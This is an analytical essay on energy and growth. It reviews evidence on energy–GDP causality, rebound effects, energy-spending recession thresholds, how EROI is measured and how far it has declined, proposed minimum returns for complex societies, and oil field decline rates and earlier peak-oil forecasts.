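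Stern repeated the test for the United States with capital and labour included, and gave more weight to fuels that are worth more per unit of heat, such as electricity. He found that energy use did Granger-cause GDP. Studies of Korea and Canada that used his method had the same result. A later study found long-run causation from energy to GDP across 16 Asian countries, but across 22 OECD countries causation ran both ways.

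Tests that include energy prices instead of capital often show that growth drives energy use, rather than the reverse. The largest that Stern reviews, by Valeria Costantini and Chiara Martini, covers 26 OECD countries from 1978 to 2005. It found that energy use and GDP influenced each other in the short run, but that growth drove energy use in the long run. Stern's explanation is that the two kinds of test measure different relationships, which can both exist at once. A test on output, capital, labour and energy models production and shows what energy adds to output, while a test on energy, income and prices models demand and shows how much energy people buy as they grow richer.

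These results justify rejecting the idea that energy use is just a by-product of growth. They don't show how much output would fall under a lasting shortage, because the data come mostly from decades when supply was growing.

### Rebound and the limits of saving energy

A more efficient car makes driving cheaper, so people drive more, and they spend some of the money they save on other things that take energy to make. Rebound is the share of the expected energy saving lost this way. If engineers expect to save 10 units of energy and use falls by only 4, the rebound is 60%. If rebound exceeds 100%, energy use rises, which economists call backfire. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that backfire occurs, and researchers have argued for and against this view in recent decades (Stern, 2025, *The rebound effect*).

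Stern cites surveys in which rebound among consumers is typically 10–30%, but these leave out effects on the wider economy. Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies that tried to include them. Twenty-one of these simulated all the markets in an economy, and their average rebound was 58%, with a median of 55%. Brockway and colleagues conclude that rebound may erode more than half of the expected savings. They place limited confidence in the exact figures, since changing the assumptions produced anything from about 12% to over 200%. The results depend especially on how easily firms can replace other inputs with energy. They also depend on trade. One simulation gave a rebound of more than 100% for Scotland and another gave about 30% for the whole United Kingdom, largely because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to England and Wales.

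Several statistical studies put rebound higher still. *Do Energy Efficiency Improvements Reduce Energy Use?* (Berner, Bruns and colleagues, 2021) estimates 78% to 101% after two years in France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (Santetti, 2025) finds a rebound close to 100% in the United States, with the savings gone within about three years. Both studies look for drops in energy use that other variables in the model do not explain, treat them as efficiency improvements, and track energy use afterwards. But a mild winter or a temporary factory closure can also lower energy use, and if the model misses that cause, the return to normal looks like rebound. Stern (2020) says there is no definitive estimate, though some evidence suggests a large effect.

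High rebound helps explain why the world has not achieved absolute decoupling, and it makes forecasts of falling energy demand less believable. But it does not show that growth requires more energy. With a rebound of 100%, people use as much energy as before and get more heat, light and motion from it, which is what growth on a flat supply requires. If supply could not grow, extra demand would raise the price of energy instead of the quantity used.

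### Do recessions follow when energy spending nears 10% of GDP?

Biteau's argument about investment relies on a rough rule that a recession follows once energy costs reach about 8–10% of GDP. American history appears to fit. Energy spending rose from about 8% of GDP in 1973 to 10% in 1975, passed 13% in 1980–81 and came close to 10% in 2008. A recession accompanied each increase, and those that began in late 1973 and late 2007 started with the share at 8% or 9%, within Biteau's range.

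High energy spending as a share of GDP does not always bring a recession. Energy spending stayed at or above 10% of GDP from 1975 to 1985, yet the American economy grew strongly in 1976–78 and 1983–85. A recession can also start when the share is lower, as in 2001, when it was below 8%. A sudden rise in energy prices looks much more dangerous than prices that are high but steady.

The reason is that people cannot quickly change their cars, homes or commutes, so when oil becomes more expensive, they buy nearly as much of it and spend less on other things. According to the economist James Hamilton, whose work Stern reviews, this drop in spending causes more of the short-run damage than the loss of energy as an input to production. Hamilton argues that past recessions would have been mild, or merely slowdowns, if oil prices had not risen, and that the 2008 surge was a major cause of the 2008–2009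 recession. Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí found that the effect of oil shocks had weakened over time, a conclusion Hamilton disputes. Other factors also contributed to these recessions, including high interest rates around 1980 and the banking crisis in 2008.

Oil shocks are therefore an unreliable guide to the effects of a slow decline in energy supply. If prices rose gradually, households and firms would have time to adapt, and steady energy spending of 10% or 12% of GDP would not necessarily stop investment. But a slow decline could still cause a series of price spikes, each followed by a recession and a collapse in prices that discourages investment in new supply. Biteau's worry about investment would then hold even without his threshold.

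### Can output grow for ever on fixed energy?

In *Can Economic Growth Last?*, the physicist Tom Murphy argues that economic growth would eventually stop. He assumes that energy use must level off at some point, because continued growth would make the planet unbearably hot within a few centuries. Greater efficiency could then keep the economy growing for a while. But about two-thirds of American energy goes into engines and power stations that turn heat into motion or electricity, and thermodynamics limits how efficient they can be. An engine running between 1,500 kelvin and room temperature could convert at most 80% of its heat, and real engines fall short of their limits. Murphy guesses that overall efficiency can double at most, which would take about 70 years at 1% a year. He adds that even tripling or quadrupling it would only delay the end of growth.

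After that, growth has to come from activities that use almost no additional energy, such as financial services, fashion or psychotherapy. Murphy finds that with growth of 5% a year, these activities would make up 98% of the economy by the end of the century. At 2%, the economy would still be seven times larger after 100 years and 52 times larger after 200. If the energy bill stayed the same, its share of output would fall from 7% to 1% and then to little more than 0.1%. Murphy doubts that something everyone needs, and whose supply has reached a physical limit, could become so cheap, because a few rich people could buy all of it. If food became that cheap, he argues, farmers would be too poor to enjoy what the rest of society produced.

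Economists reply that GDP measures value, which has no fixed relation to energy or materials. Jeroen van den Bergh, whose argument Stern summarises, holds that more and smarter capital can turn the same quantity of wood fibre into more sophisticated and valuable products. A necessity can also shrink to a small part of spending, as food has in rich countries. Farmers there avoided destitution because most left for other work and those who remained each produced far more.

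That reply does not fully answer Murphy, since food and energy became cheap while their supply was growing. In Stern's formula, energy's share of costs rises as capital accumulates, and growth eventually stops, if energy supply is fixed, efficiency has stopped improving, and it is hard to substitute other inputs for energy. If a few people tried to buy up the world's energy, they would drive up its price, and energy would no longer be a negligible share of the economy. Growth could continue forever only if people eventually wanted hardly any more energy however rich they became, and nobody knows whether they would.

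At ordinary growth rates this problem is at least several decades away, but explosive growth in physical industry would face it almost immediately. If output doubled every two years while the energy bill stayed the same, energy's share of output would fall from 7% to less than 0.01% in 20 years, even though the new output would consist of factories and robots that take energy to build and run.

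## How far has the energy return on fossil fuels fallen, and how low can it go?

Two premises of the argument against a singularity are that fossil fuels return less and less energy (premise 2) and that a complex society cannot maintain itself once the return drops too low (premise 3). Published estimates of this return (EROI) for oil and gas range from about 2 to more than 1,000. They are hard to compare because much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers count.

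### Where researchers count the costs

Researchers can measure the return at several points between the oil well and the user. At extraction, they compare the energy in crude oil with the energy used to get it out of the ground. At the point of use, they compare the energy in the petrol or electricity that reaches the customer with all the energy used so far, including for refining and transport. For societal EROI, they also include the energy used for infrastructure, labour and other parts of the wider economy that support the industry. For a newer measure, they go one step past delivery and count the heat or motion that customers get from the fuel.

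The energy return on oil from a single field depends on where it is measured. If a company uses 4 units of energy to extract oil containing 100 units, the return at extraction is 25. Refineries and tankers use another 10 units, so the return at the point of use is 100 ÷ 14, or about 7. A car turns a fifth of the fuel's energy into motion, so drivers get 20 units of motion for the 14 units used, a return of 1.4.

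An EROI therefore means little unless its boundary is clear. Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, point out that analysts have often compared fossil fuels at the mine or well with renewable electricity as delivered to the customer, which leaves out the energy needed to turn crude oil or coal into usable forms.

### Three formulas for the same system

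Even researchers who measure at the same point can disagree, because energy companies consume some of their own output. A refinery, for example, burns part of the fuel it makes. *What Do EROIs Measure?* (Norway and Cavalié, 2026) compares three ways of handling this self-consumption. The internal formula counts it as both output and input, the standard formula counts it only as input, and the external formula counts it as neither.

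A gas field might produce 100 units of energy, burn 20 to run its own pumps and deliver 80. Factories elsewhere might use 5 units to make the field's pipes and machinery.

| Formula | Calculation | Worked case | EROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | (output + self-consumption) ÷ (outside input + self-consumption) | 100 ÷ 25 | 4 |
| Standard | output ÷ (outside input + self-consumption) | 80 ÷ 25 | 3.2 |
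| External | output ÷ outside input | 80 ÷ 5 | 16 |

Whichever formula an analyst picks, society receives 80 units and gives up 5, so it gains 75.

Norway and Cavalié prefer the external formula because it tracks how much energy a system delivers. If a gas field always burns a quarter of what it produces, its internal EROI can never exceed 4 and its standard EROI can never exceed 3, however much gas it delivers for each unit of outside input. Even if the field needed no outside input, a thought experiment they call the Horn of Plenty, the internal formula would still give 4 and the standard formula 3. They conclude that these two formulas measure how efficiently the process runs, and that only the external formula measures society's surplus.

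That conclusion underrates the internal formula. The share of energy left over is 1 − 1/EROI. An internal EROI of 4 leaves 75% of the 100 units produced, and an external EROI of 16 leaves 93.75% of the 80 units delivered, so both give 75 units. The standard formula doesn't give 75 units with either total, because its EROI of 3.2 implies a share of about 69%, which is 69 units if applied to production and 55 if applied to deliveries. Norway and Cavalié warn that the choice of formula can make the same energy system look safe or close to crisis. That is true of the EROI value, but applying the internal value to production or the external value to deliveries gives the same surplus.

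Aramendia and colleagues describe the main objection to the external formula, which is that it can give extremely high values for self-sufficient systems and hide how much energy they need. If a deposit's operators burn 95 of every 100 units they extract and take only 0.1 units from outside, the external EROI is 50, but they must extract 2,000 units to deliver 100. Norway and Cavalié reply that the high value is correct, because society gets a large surplus for what it puts in. That is true of how much energy the rest of the economy must give up, but the internal formula is the better guide to how quickly a finite deposit runs out.

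Energy industries also supply one another, as when a coal mine runs on electricity from a wind farm. Norway and Cavalié show how this can distort comparisons. Plants A and B each need 1 unit of outside input. Plant A delivers 10 units and burns another 9 itself, while plant B delivers 20. Together they return 30 units for 2, an EROI of 15. If plant B instead sends 9 units to plant A, A can deliver everything it makes. A then delivers 19 units and B delivers 11, so the total is still 30, but A appears to have an EROI of 19 and the average for the two plants appears to be 19.5. To correct this, analysts have to add to A's input the share of B's input used to make those 9 units, which is 9 ÷ 20, or 0.45. A's EROI is then 19 ÷ 1.45, or 13.1, B's is still 20, and the weighted average is again 15.

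These choices can change published values several-fold. For Chinese coal between 1995 and 2010, Norway and Cavalié get external values of roughly 85 to 220, compared with 25 to 35 under the standard formula. Both sets decline over the period.

### American oil and gas since 1919

The longest series built from records of actual energy use covers the United States. In *A New Long Term Assessment of Energy Return on Investment (EROI)*, Guilford, Hall and colleagues (2011) estimated the return for 13 years between 1919 and 2007 with the standard formula, dividing the energy in each year's oil and gas by the energy the industry used that year. They took the fuel and electricity used on site from census data on the mining industries. To estimate the energy used to make equipment and materials, they multiplied the industry's spending by 14 megajoules per dollar, at 2005 prices. Plausible alternatives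 to that multiplier change the results by up to about 25%.

| | Output (EJ) | Energy used by the industry (EJ) | EROI of production | EROI of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1919 | 2.7 | 0.17 | 15.8 | 1,229 |
| 1939 | 11.3 | 0.57 | 19.9 | 295 |
| 1954 | 26.0 | 1.10 | 23.7 | 61 |
| 1972 | 47.2 | 2.38 | 19.9 | 12 |
| 1982 | 41.3 | 5.35 | 7.7 | 3 |
| 1992 | 40.0 | 2.46 | 16.2 | 5 |
| 2007 | 38.0 | 3.57 | 10.7 | 5 |

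The return on production stayed between 16 and 24 until 1972, then fell to 7.7 by 1982. High oil prices had set off a drilling boom. Over those ten years, the energy needed for the industry's equipment and materials almost quadrupled, while its use of fuel and electricity on site rose by only 13% and its output fell by 12%. Depletion cannot explain all of the fall in the return, because the return doubled between 1982 and 1992. Guilford and colleagues found that the return tends to be lower in years of heavy drilling, on top of a slow long-term decline.

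Accounting choices also affect the low points. Guilford and colleagues counted all equipment spending in the year of purchase. An alternative calculation, which spreads these costs over time and corrects some gaps in the data, gives 10.3 for 1982 and 12.3 for 2007. Earlier studies differ more. A 2005 study by Cutler Cleveland put the return at about 30 in 1972, compared with 20 in Guilford and colleagues' study.

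All these figures combine oil and gas, because the industry's records do. Most of the fuel used on site is natural gas, and oil needs more pumping than gas. Guilford and colleagues therefore think the return on oil alone would be much lower.

Writers on depletion often say that American oil returned 100 units of energy for every unit spent in the 1930s, a figure that probably refers to discovery rather than production. The return on discovery compares the energy in newly found oil and gas with the energy spent looking for it. It was 295 in 1939 and 61 in 1954, so it passed 100 somewhere in between. The production series has no value close to 100, and it is production that includes the energy companies spend drilling wells and pumping for decades after a find. The early discovery values are also rough, because Guilford and colleagues assumed that exploration took 16% of the industry's energy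 in every year, a share they calculated from spending between 1992 and 2006.

The EROI of production can also exceed 100 under the external formula. In 1939 the industry's equipment and materials took only 0.079 EJ, which gives an external EROI of 143. Norway and Cavalié get between 15 and 24 for 2007, depending on the cost data. Comparing 100 for the 1930s with 11 for 2007 therefore mixes either discovery with production or one formula with another. The standard EROI of production fell by a little under half between 1939 and 2007.

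Changes in output have affected American net energy much more than changes in EROI. Between 1954 and 2007 EROI fell by more than half, but net energy (output minus all inputs) grew from 24.9 to 34.4 EJ because the industry produced more. Net energy in 2007 was 10.4 EJ lower than in 1972, when production was near its peak. Lower output accounts for 9.2 EJ of that difference, and the industry's higher energy use for only 1.2 EJ. The series stops just before tight oil reversed the long decline in American production.

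### Estimates for the world

No comparable records exist for the whole world, so researchers have had to find substitutes. Court and Fizaine (2017), in *Long-term estimates of the energy-return-on-investment (EROI) of coal, oil, and gas*, used prices. Suppose a dollar buys 160 megajoules of oil, and producers sell their oil for 1.2 times what it costs them. The oil then cost 83 cents to produce. If the world economy uses 8 megajoules per dollar of output on average, spending 83 cents uses about 6.7 megajoules. The EROI is 160 ÷ 6.7, or 24. As a formula,

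EROI = *m* ÷ (*P* × *I*),

where *m* is the ratio of price to cost, *P* is the price of a unit of energy and *I* is the energy intensity of the world economy.

With this method, Court and Fizaine found that the returns on oil and gas peaked in the 1930s and 1940s, at about 50 for oil and about 150 for gas, and have declined since. They found that the return on coal had not yet peaked, and their model puts the peak between 2025 and 2045, at around 95. If they are right, the return on coal has been rising, contrary to premise 2.

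Prices allow estimates of the energy return as far back as 1800, but they are a doubtful measure of the energy used to produce fuel. Oil-exporting countries raised prices steeply in 1973, which lowers the calculated return even though their wells needed no more energy than before. Court and Fizaine also use American prices for coal and gas throughout, and for oil until 1944. They concede that a single world price is a coarse assumption for coal, which is expensive to ship. Their high estimates for the 1930s show that fuel was cheap in America relative to other goods, and may overstate the actual energy return.

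An earlier paper, *A Preliminary Investigation of Energy Return on Energy Investment* (2009), estimated the global energy return on oil and gas at about 18 at the wellhead.

Estimates for finished fuels are much lower. A 2019 study led by Paul Brockway, covering all fossil fuels from 1995 to 2011, found a return of about 30 at extraction but only about 6 at the final stage, where customers buy petrol, gas or electricity. The study's press release from the University of Leeds, *Fossil fuels offer a poor return on energy investment*, gives a decline of roughly 23% at the final stage over the 16 years, but in the study itself, 23% is the decline at extraction, and the final-stage return fell by 11%.

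Aramendia and colleagues extended this work to the years from 1971 to 2020. They took the energy industry's own consumption from the International Energy Agency's energy balances and estimated its suppliers' consumption from a model of world trade. At the final stage, the return on fossil fuels fell from about 9.6 to 8.5. They multiplied each value by the average efficiency of the engines, furnaces and other devices that use the fuel. The resulting return, at the useful stage, rose from 2.9 to 3.5.

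The useful-stage average combines fuels with very different returns. The return on gas fell from 14.3 to 9.5, while the return on coal rose from 5.3 to 7.2 and that on oil products stayed at about 2. Returns differ just as much between uses. In 2020 fossil fuels had a useful-stage return of 14.1 for low-temperature heating but only 1.6 for road transport, because a car engine wastes most of its fuel while a boiler wastes little.

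These series may look flatter than the true returns, because Aramendia and colleagues could not include the energy used to make the fossil fuel industry's buildings and equipment. They accept that this makes their values too high. In the American data, equipment and materials caused most of the swings. If oil companies now need many more rigs and wells for each barrel, the global series leave out part of the energy used to make them.

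### Why the return falls faster at the well

When a fuel's EROI at extraction is high, extraction accounts for only a small part of the energy used to supply the finished product. In Brockway's study, a return of 30 at extraction means companies use 3.3 units of energy to extract 100. A return of 6 at the final stage means they use 16.7 units in total. The other 13.4 units go mostly into refining, power generation and delivery, which use about the same amount of energy however deep the oil lies.

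If the return at extraction halves from 30 to 15, the energy used in extraction doubles to 6.7 units and the total energy used rises to 20, so the final-stage return falls only from 6 to 5. Studies at the wellhead can therefore report steep declines while studies of finished fuels report small ones. At the useful stage, better engines and furnaces have offset even the small decline. Figures from Aramendia and colleagues imply that people turned about 30% of the energy in fossil fuels into useful heat or motion in 1971 and about 41% in 2020.

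The final-stage return will fall more noticeably if extraction keeps getting harder. Halving the return at extraction again, from 15 to 7.5, would raise the total energy used to supply the fuel to about 27 units and lower the final-stage return from 5 to 3.7. Another halving would lower it to 2.5. Each halving takes a larger fraction off the final-stage return because extraction accounts for a growing share of the energy used.

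### How much energy is left for society?

If the energy industry produces *G* units and has an EROI of *R*, it uses *G*/*R* units itself. That leaves *G* − *G*/*R*, or *G* × (1 − 1/*R*), for the rest of society. To supply one unit of net energy, the industry must produce 1 ÷ (1 − 1/*R*) units.

| EROI | Share left for society | Gross supply per unit of net energy | Extra gross supply compared with the row above |
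|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 1.02 | – |
| 20 | 95% | 1.05 | 3% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.11 | 6% |
| 5 | 80% | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 67% | 1.50 | 20% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.00 | 33% |

Researchers call this relationship the net energy cliff because, on a graph, the share of energy left for society is almost flat at high returns and then drops sharply as returns fall. Norway and Cavalié place the start of the steep part at an EROI of about 10 to 15. The curve shows the share left at each level of EROI, but not how quickly EROI falls. If EROI takes decades to fall, the share left for society will also fall over decades.

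Suppose the return on the world's whole energy supply fell from 10 to 5 over 30 years. Gross supply would have to grow by an extra 0.4% a year to offset the decline. That is less than a third of the 1.4% a year by which world energy supply grew over the past decade. If gross supply did not grow, net energy would shrink by 0.4% a year. Energy intensity has been falling by about 1.3% a year, so the world economy could still grow slowly.

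A fall from 5 to 2 over the same period would be far more serious. If gross supply stayed flat, net energy would shrink by about 1.6% a year, faster than energy intensity has been falling. Biteau cites a similarly severe estimate for oil, in which oil production uses 15% of oil's energy today and half in 2050. That corresponds to a fall in EROI from about 6.7 to 2, and would cut net energy from a constant flow of oil by almost 2% a year. Because oil supplies only part of the world's energy, the effect on total net energy would be smaller unless coal and gas declined just as fast.

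The net-share formula does not work for useful-stage returns, because they divide useful energy by final energy. For a useful-stage return of 3.5, the formula would put the energy industry's share of the total at 29%. But the industry also loses part of its own fuel as waste heat, so its inputs have to be scaled down to useful energy too. If it uses energy as efficiently as the average customer, its share is still 1 ÷ 8.5, or 12%, as at the final stage. Low useful-stage returns reflect the energy wasted in engines and boilers and are not evidence that society is near the net energy cliff.

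### Does a complex society need a minimum return?

A society's energy system has to return more energy than it uses, so its overall energy return must stay above 1. A single fuel's return can be lower. If electricity were plentiful, people might use more than one unit of it to obtain a unit of jet fuel, since aircraft need a liquid fuel. Proponents of premise 3 set the minimum much higher, and many say a complex civilisation needs a return of at least 10. Three studies provide the most support for such claims.

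In 2009, Charles Hall, Stephen Balogh and David Murphy proposed a minimum energy return of about 3 for oil. They reasoned that a barrel at the wellhead is useless until someone refines and transports it, and has a vehicle and a road to use it on. *Oil Peak and the Decline of Net Energy* (Nakaya and Matsushima, 2025) reports that Hall's group calculated that transport, vehicles and roads took the equivalent of 64% of the energy produced in the United States. That leaves 36%, so about 2.8 units must be extracted for every unit available for other uses.

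This minimum is measured at extraction but covers costs far beyond it. It also reflects one country, with long distances and large cars, so a society with more railways or lighter vehicles would have a lower minimum. Much of what the calculation counts as a cost is something people want. Roads serve everyone who drives on them, so subtracting the energy used to build and repair them understates the benefit of oil.

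Nakaya and Matsushima used the same 64% in a model of world oil, and found that the return drops below 1 by 2081. They describe this as the point at which oil no longer delivers net energy. The result depends on counting vehicles and roads as energy inputs, as Hall and his co-authors did. It also depends on the model's assumption that the return is proportional to the oil left in the ground, with fixed constants for technology, so the return has to fall towards zero as people use oil. The equations also make the stock of oil-related equipment peak in the year the return reaches 1, so the peak is not independent evidence for the date.

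In 2014 Jessica Lambert and others compared countries' societal EROI with their scores on the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, education and income. Norway and Cavalié report that countries scoring above 0.75 generally had a societal EROI above about 20. They add that estimates of the minimum EROI needed for a prosperous society remain speculative.

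This kind of correlation cannot establish a threshold, because it doesn't show what would happen to a prosperous country if its return fell from 20 to 10. Causation can also run the other way, since a rich country can afford efficient machinery and good fuel. If researchers infer a country's return from prices, as Court and Fizaine do for the world, part of the correlation results from the calculation itself. In their formula, price times energy intensity is roughly energy spending as a share of GDP, so a country with a high income and a modest energy bill gets a high EROI by definition. Its high income also raises its human development score.

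Florian Fizaine and Victor Court derived a minimum EROI of about 11 in 2016. They estimated statistically that the American economy stops growing when energy spending exceeds 11% of GDP, and converted this share into an EROI. Under the price formula, if producers sell energy for 1.2 times its cost, an 11% share gives an EROI of 1.2 ÷ 0.11, or about 11. Their threshold is therefore a version of the rule that recessions follow when energy spending nears 10% of GDP, and it has the same weakness, since the American economy has grown strongly for years at a time with spending that high.

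The same formula converts Sweden's energy spending in 1800, about 90% of GDP, into a return of just 1.3. Sweden was poor then, but it had a central government, a navy and universities. A return inferred from prices may separate rich societies from poor ones, but it does not mark the point at which a society collapses.

The proposed minimums also conflict with the measurements. Aramendia and colleagues put the world's fossil fuel return at 8.5 at the final stage, and including the energy used for equipment would lower it. Societal EROI counts even more energy inputs, so it must be lower still. Yet fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and complex societies exist. A minimum of 10 or 20 therefore cannot apply to returns measured in this way. It might hold on some other scale, such as returns at the wellhead, but nobody can say how close the world is to a minimum without measuring the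 world's return on the same scale.

### Can a society run on a low return?

In principle, an energy source with any return above 1 can support a complex society if it produces enough gross energy with few workers and little capital. If two sources must each supply 1,000 units of net energy, the one with an EROI of 20 must produce 1,053 units, and the one with an EROI of 3 must produce 1,500. If the first needs one worker per unit, it employs 1,053 people. If the second is highly automated and needs one worker for every two units, it employs 750, which leaves more people free to do other work. The complex societies Tainter describes need this surplus of people and resources, which EROI measures only indirectly.

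Greater efficiency also lowers the return a society needs. If the EROI fell from 10 to 3, the share of energy left for society would drop from 90% to 67%. If people meanwhile doubled the useful heat and motion they got from each unit, they would still get 48% more of both than before from the same gross supply.

Analysts can even raise a source's energy return above a proposed minimum by changing which inputs they count. Suppose a source returns 10 units of energy for every unit spent. If its owner spends 1 unit and reinvests the 10 it returns in more of the same equipment, the new equipment returns 100. Counting only the first unit as an input gives a return of 100, though the equipment is no better and most of the energy arrives later. Because a society could meet such a minimum just by changing how it counts inputs, the minimum is not a physical limit.

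Proponents of a minimum have a sound answer to some of this. A society cannot make up for a low return by producing ever more energy, because its workers, suitable sites, mines and investment money are limited. At a return of 1.1, it would have to produce 11 units to keep one, and the energy industry would probably crowd out everything else. This argument does not set a single minimum, because the minimum depends on how much labour and capital each unit of energy takes. The argument is stronger at returns of 2 or 3 than at 10, where switching to even a perfect energy source would add only 11% to net supply.

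A lower energy return also makes producers use up a fossil fuel deposit faster if they power their work from it, and cheap labour and capital cannot prevent this. At an EROI of 3, they extract 1.5 units for each unit of net energy, compared with 1.05 at an EROI of 20. A deposit that could supply society for 50 years at an EROI of 20 would last only 35 years at an EROI of 3.

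## Is oil running short or getting worse?

The world used about 105 million barrels of oil a day (mb/d) in 2025. Besides crude oil, this total includes biofuels and natural gas liquids, such as ethane and propane, which companies separate from natural gas. Total supply can therefore keep rising while the supply of ordinary crude stays flat, and the new barrels may be worse than the ones they replace.

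### What makes one barrel better than another?

A barrel of oil is better if it takes less energy to extract and refine, if it is lighter and contains less sulphur, or if more of it becomes diesel and jet fuel. A new source can be better in one of these ways and worse in another.

*Peak oil and the low-carbon energy transition* (Delannoy et al., 2021) collects estimates of the energy return (EROI) for each type of oil. Tight oil returns 24 to 36, although the estimate comes from a single formation, the Bakken in the northern United States. Oil sands, which contain sticky bitumen that producers mine or melt with steam, return only 3.5 to 6.4. Natural gas liquids return 5 to 7.7, but they come out of the ground with gas, so the figure depends on how analysts divide the energy used to produce them between the two.

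Delannoy and colleagues estimated the energy return on deepwater oil by dividing 22,000 by the water depth in metres. This gives 29 at 750 metres and 9 at 2,500. It is only a rough guide, because at 100 metres it would give 220, which is implausibly high.

The oil industry measures density in degrees on a scale from the American Petroleum Institute. The formula is 141.5 ÷ *s* − 131.5, where *s* is the oil's density relative to water. Water scores 10, and lighter liquids score higher. Tight oil often scores above 40, while bitumen scores about 8 and sinks in water. Heavy oil takes more energy to refine, partly because refineries have to break up its large molecules. It also tends to contain more sulphur, which refineries remove with hydrogen, usually made from natural gas.

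Tight oil is better than most conventional crude on density and sulphur, but it yields less diesel and jet fuel. Its smaller molecules suit petrol and plastics better. Natural gas liquids yield no diesel at all. Refineries can crack bitumen into diesel, but turning propane into diesel costs so much that hardly anyone does it. Most lorries, tractors and mining machines run on diesel, so they could run short of fuel even if the total number of barrels rose.

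| | Energy return | Density and sulphur | Diesel and jet fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional crude | Changes from year to year | Mostly light or medium, sulphur varies widely | Large share |
| Tight oil | 24–36 | Light, little sulphur | Smaller share |
| Oil sands | 3.5–6.4 | Very heavy, much sulphur | Small share until cracked |
| Natural gas liquids | 5–7.7 | Lightest, almost no sulphur | None |

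Barrels also differ in how much energy they contain. Delannoy and colleagues put natural gas liquids at 4.06 gigajoules (GJ) a barrel and other types of oil at 5.9 GJ. They also estimate that 40% of natural gas liquids go into plastics and other products instead of fuel, compared with 8% of most other oil. An average barrel of natural gas liquids therefore supplies 2.4 GJ of fuel, and a barrel of crude 5.4 GJ. If natural gas liquids replaced crude barrel for barrel, the total number of barrels would stay the same, but each replacement would supply less than half as much fuel.

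Conventional fields supplied 97% of the world's oil in 2000 and 77% in 2024, according to the IEA's *The Implications of Oil and Gas Field Decline Rates* (2025). Much of the new supply was tight oil, so the average barrel has become lighter and yields less diesel, but it has not clearly become harder to produce.

### How fast do oil fields decline?

As companies extract oil, the pressure in a field drops and more water comes up with the oil. Output peaks and then declines. The IEA analysed production records from about 15,000 oil and gas fields and found that output from conventional oil fields falls by an average of 5.6% a year after its peak, which is enough to halve it in 12 years.

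Output from the largest fields, known as supergiants, falls by 2.7% a year, while output from small fields falls by more than 11.6%. In the Middle East, output falls by 1.8% a year and takes 38 years to halve. In Europe, where many fields are offshore, output falls by 9.7% a year and halves in seven years.

Companies slow these declines by drilling extra wells and injecting water. The IEA estimates that if all investment stopped, world oil output would fall by 8% a year over the next decade, an annual loss of about 5.5 million barrels a day (mb/d). In 2010 the annual loss would have been 3.9 mb/d. Part of the increase comes from tight oil, whose output would drop by more than 35% in the first year without investment and by a further 15% in the second. After ten years, advanced economies would have lost 65% of their oil and gas production, and the Middle East and Russia 45%.

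Nearly 90% of investment in oil and gas production since 2019 has gone into offsetting falling output from existing fields. Any industry that barely grows spends most of its investment on replacement, so the change in cost is more informative than this share. Argus Media's *Higher spending needed to maintain oil, gas output* (2025) reports that offsetting the decline costs about $500 billion a year, and that it would cost $360 billion if fields still declined as slowly as in the 1980s. The extra $140 billion is a cost of depletion, equal to little more than 0.1% of world economic output.

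The IEA estimates that keeping oil output at today's level until 2050 would require more than 45 million barrels a day (mb/d) from new conventional fields. Companies could get about 28 mb/d by developing the 230 billion barrels they have found but not yet approved for development. For the other 18 mb/d, they would have to discover 10 billion barrels a year, slightly more than they have found in recent years. Recent discoveries replace only about a quarter of the roughly 38 billion barrels the world uses each year.

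Flat output until 2050 therefore looks possible, but only if companies develop nearly everything they have found and keep finding oil at least as fast as they do now. New conventional projects take almost 20 years from exploration licence to first production, so companies cannot respond quickly if they underestimate demand. But the IEA finds that the world needs no new oil and gas projects if demand falls fast enough to limit global warming to 1.5°C (Evans, 2025, *IEA reiterates ‘no new oil and gas needed’*).

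### Will oil production take half of oil's energy?

Biteau's forecast for 2050 comes from Delannoy and colleagues. They started with projections from GlobalShift, an oil research company, in which the energy in the world's annual oil output peaks in 2034. They gave each type of oil a low, medium or high energy return and assumed it either stayed constant or declined along one of six paths. The declines began in 2015 or when that type reached 3% of total output. For conventional oil on land and in shallow water, they used yearly estimates adapted from Court and Fizaine's price-based method.

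In the resulting 39 scenarios, oil production takes an average of 15.5% of oil's energy today and 50% in 2050. Net energy from oil peaks in 2024, ten years before gross output, and then falls by about 2% a year. Oil supplies about a third of the world's primary energy, so this decline would at first reduce total net energy by about 0.7% a year if other sources did not grow.

The result depends heavily on the assumed declines. The energy return never rises in any of the six paths, although the return on American oil and gas doubled between 1982 and 1992. In the steepest path, the return falls by 0.25 every year. If that decline began in 2015 from medium starting values, oil sands would deliver no net energy by 2031 and natural gas liquids none by 2037. Most producers would stop before then, unless they had very cheap gas or electricity to run on.

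The averages also obscure how much of the projected oil would provide almost no net energy. Delannoy and colleagues forecast that production will take 50% of oil's energy at the end of the period, but they also give an average return of 6.7, which would normally imply 15%. Both figures can be right if returns vary widely. For example, if half the oil returned 12.4 and the other half returned 1, the average would be 6.7, but production would take 54% of the energy. The 50% forecast therefore implies that companies will keep producing a great deal of oil that yields almost no net energy. If they stopped, society would have much less oil but only slightly less net energy.

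Delannoy and colleagues say that their scenarios will probably not match reality, and that they were more interested in comparing net with gross energy than in predicting when the peak will come. Their work gives good reason to expect net energy from oil to peak earlier and fall faster than gross energy, but it does not establish that half of oil's energy will go into producing it.

### How did earlier peak forecasts turn out?

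In 1956 the Shell geophysicist Marion King Hubbert predicted that oil production in the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii would peak in 1965 if companies could recover 150 billion barrels in all, or in 1970 if they could recover 200 billion. Production peaked in 1970, at a rate nearly 20% above his higher estimate, and stayed close to his curve until the early 2000s. Tight oil later raised American output to a new record.

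In 1998, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère applied Hubbert's approach to world oil production and expected conventional oil to peak around 2005. According to Delannoy and colleagues, the IEA later accepted that conventional oil production had peaked between 2005 and 2008. But total oil production kept growing, partly because of tight oil, which many forecasters had left out.

The IEA made a similar mistake in 2018, when it warned of a supply crunch by 2025 unless tight oil production doubled or tripled. Figures from the agency's monthly report, cited in WAM's *World oil demand forecast to fall by 2.7 mb/d in 2026* (2026), imply that supply averaged 106.3 million barrels a day in 2025, over 1 million more than demand.

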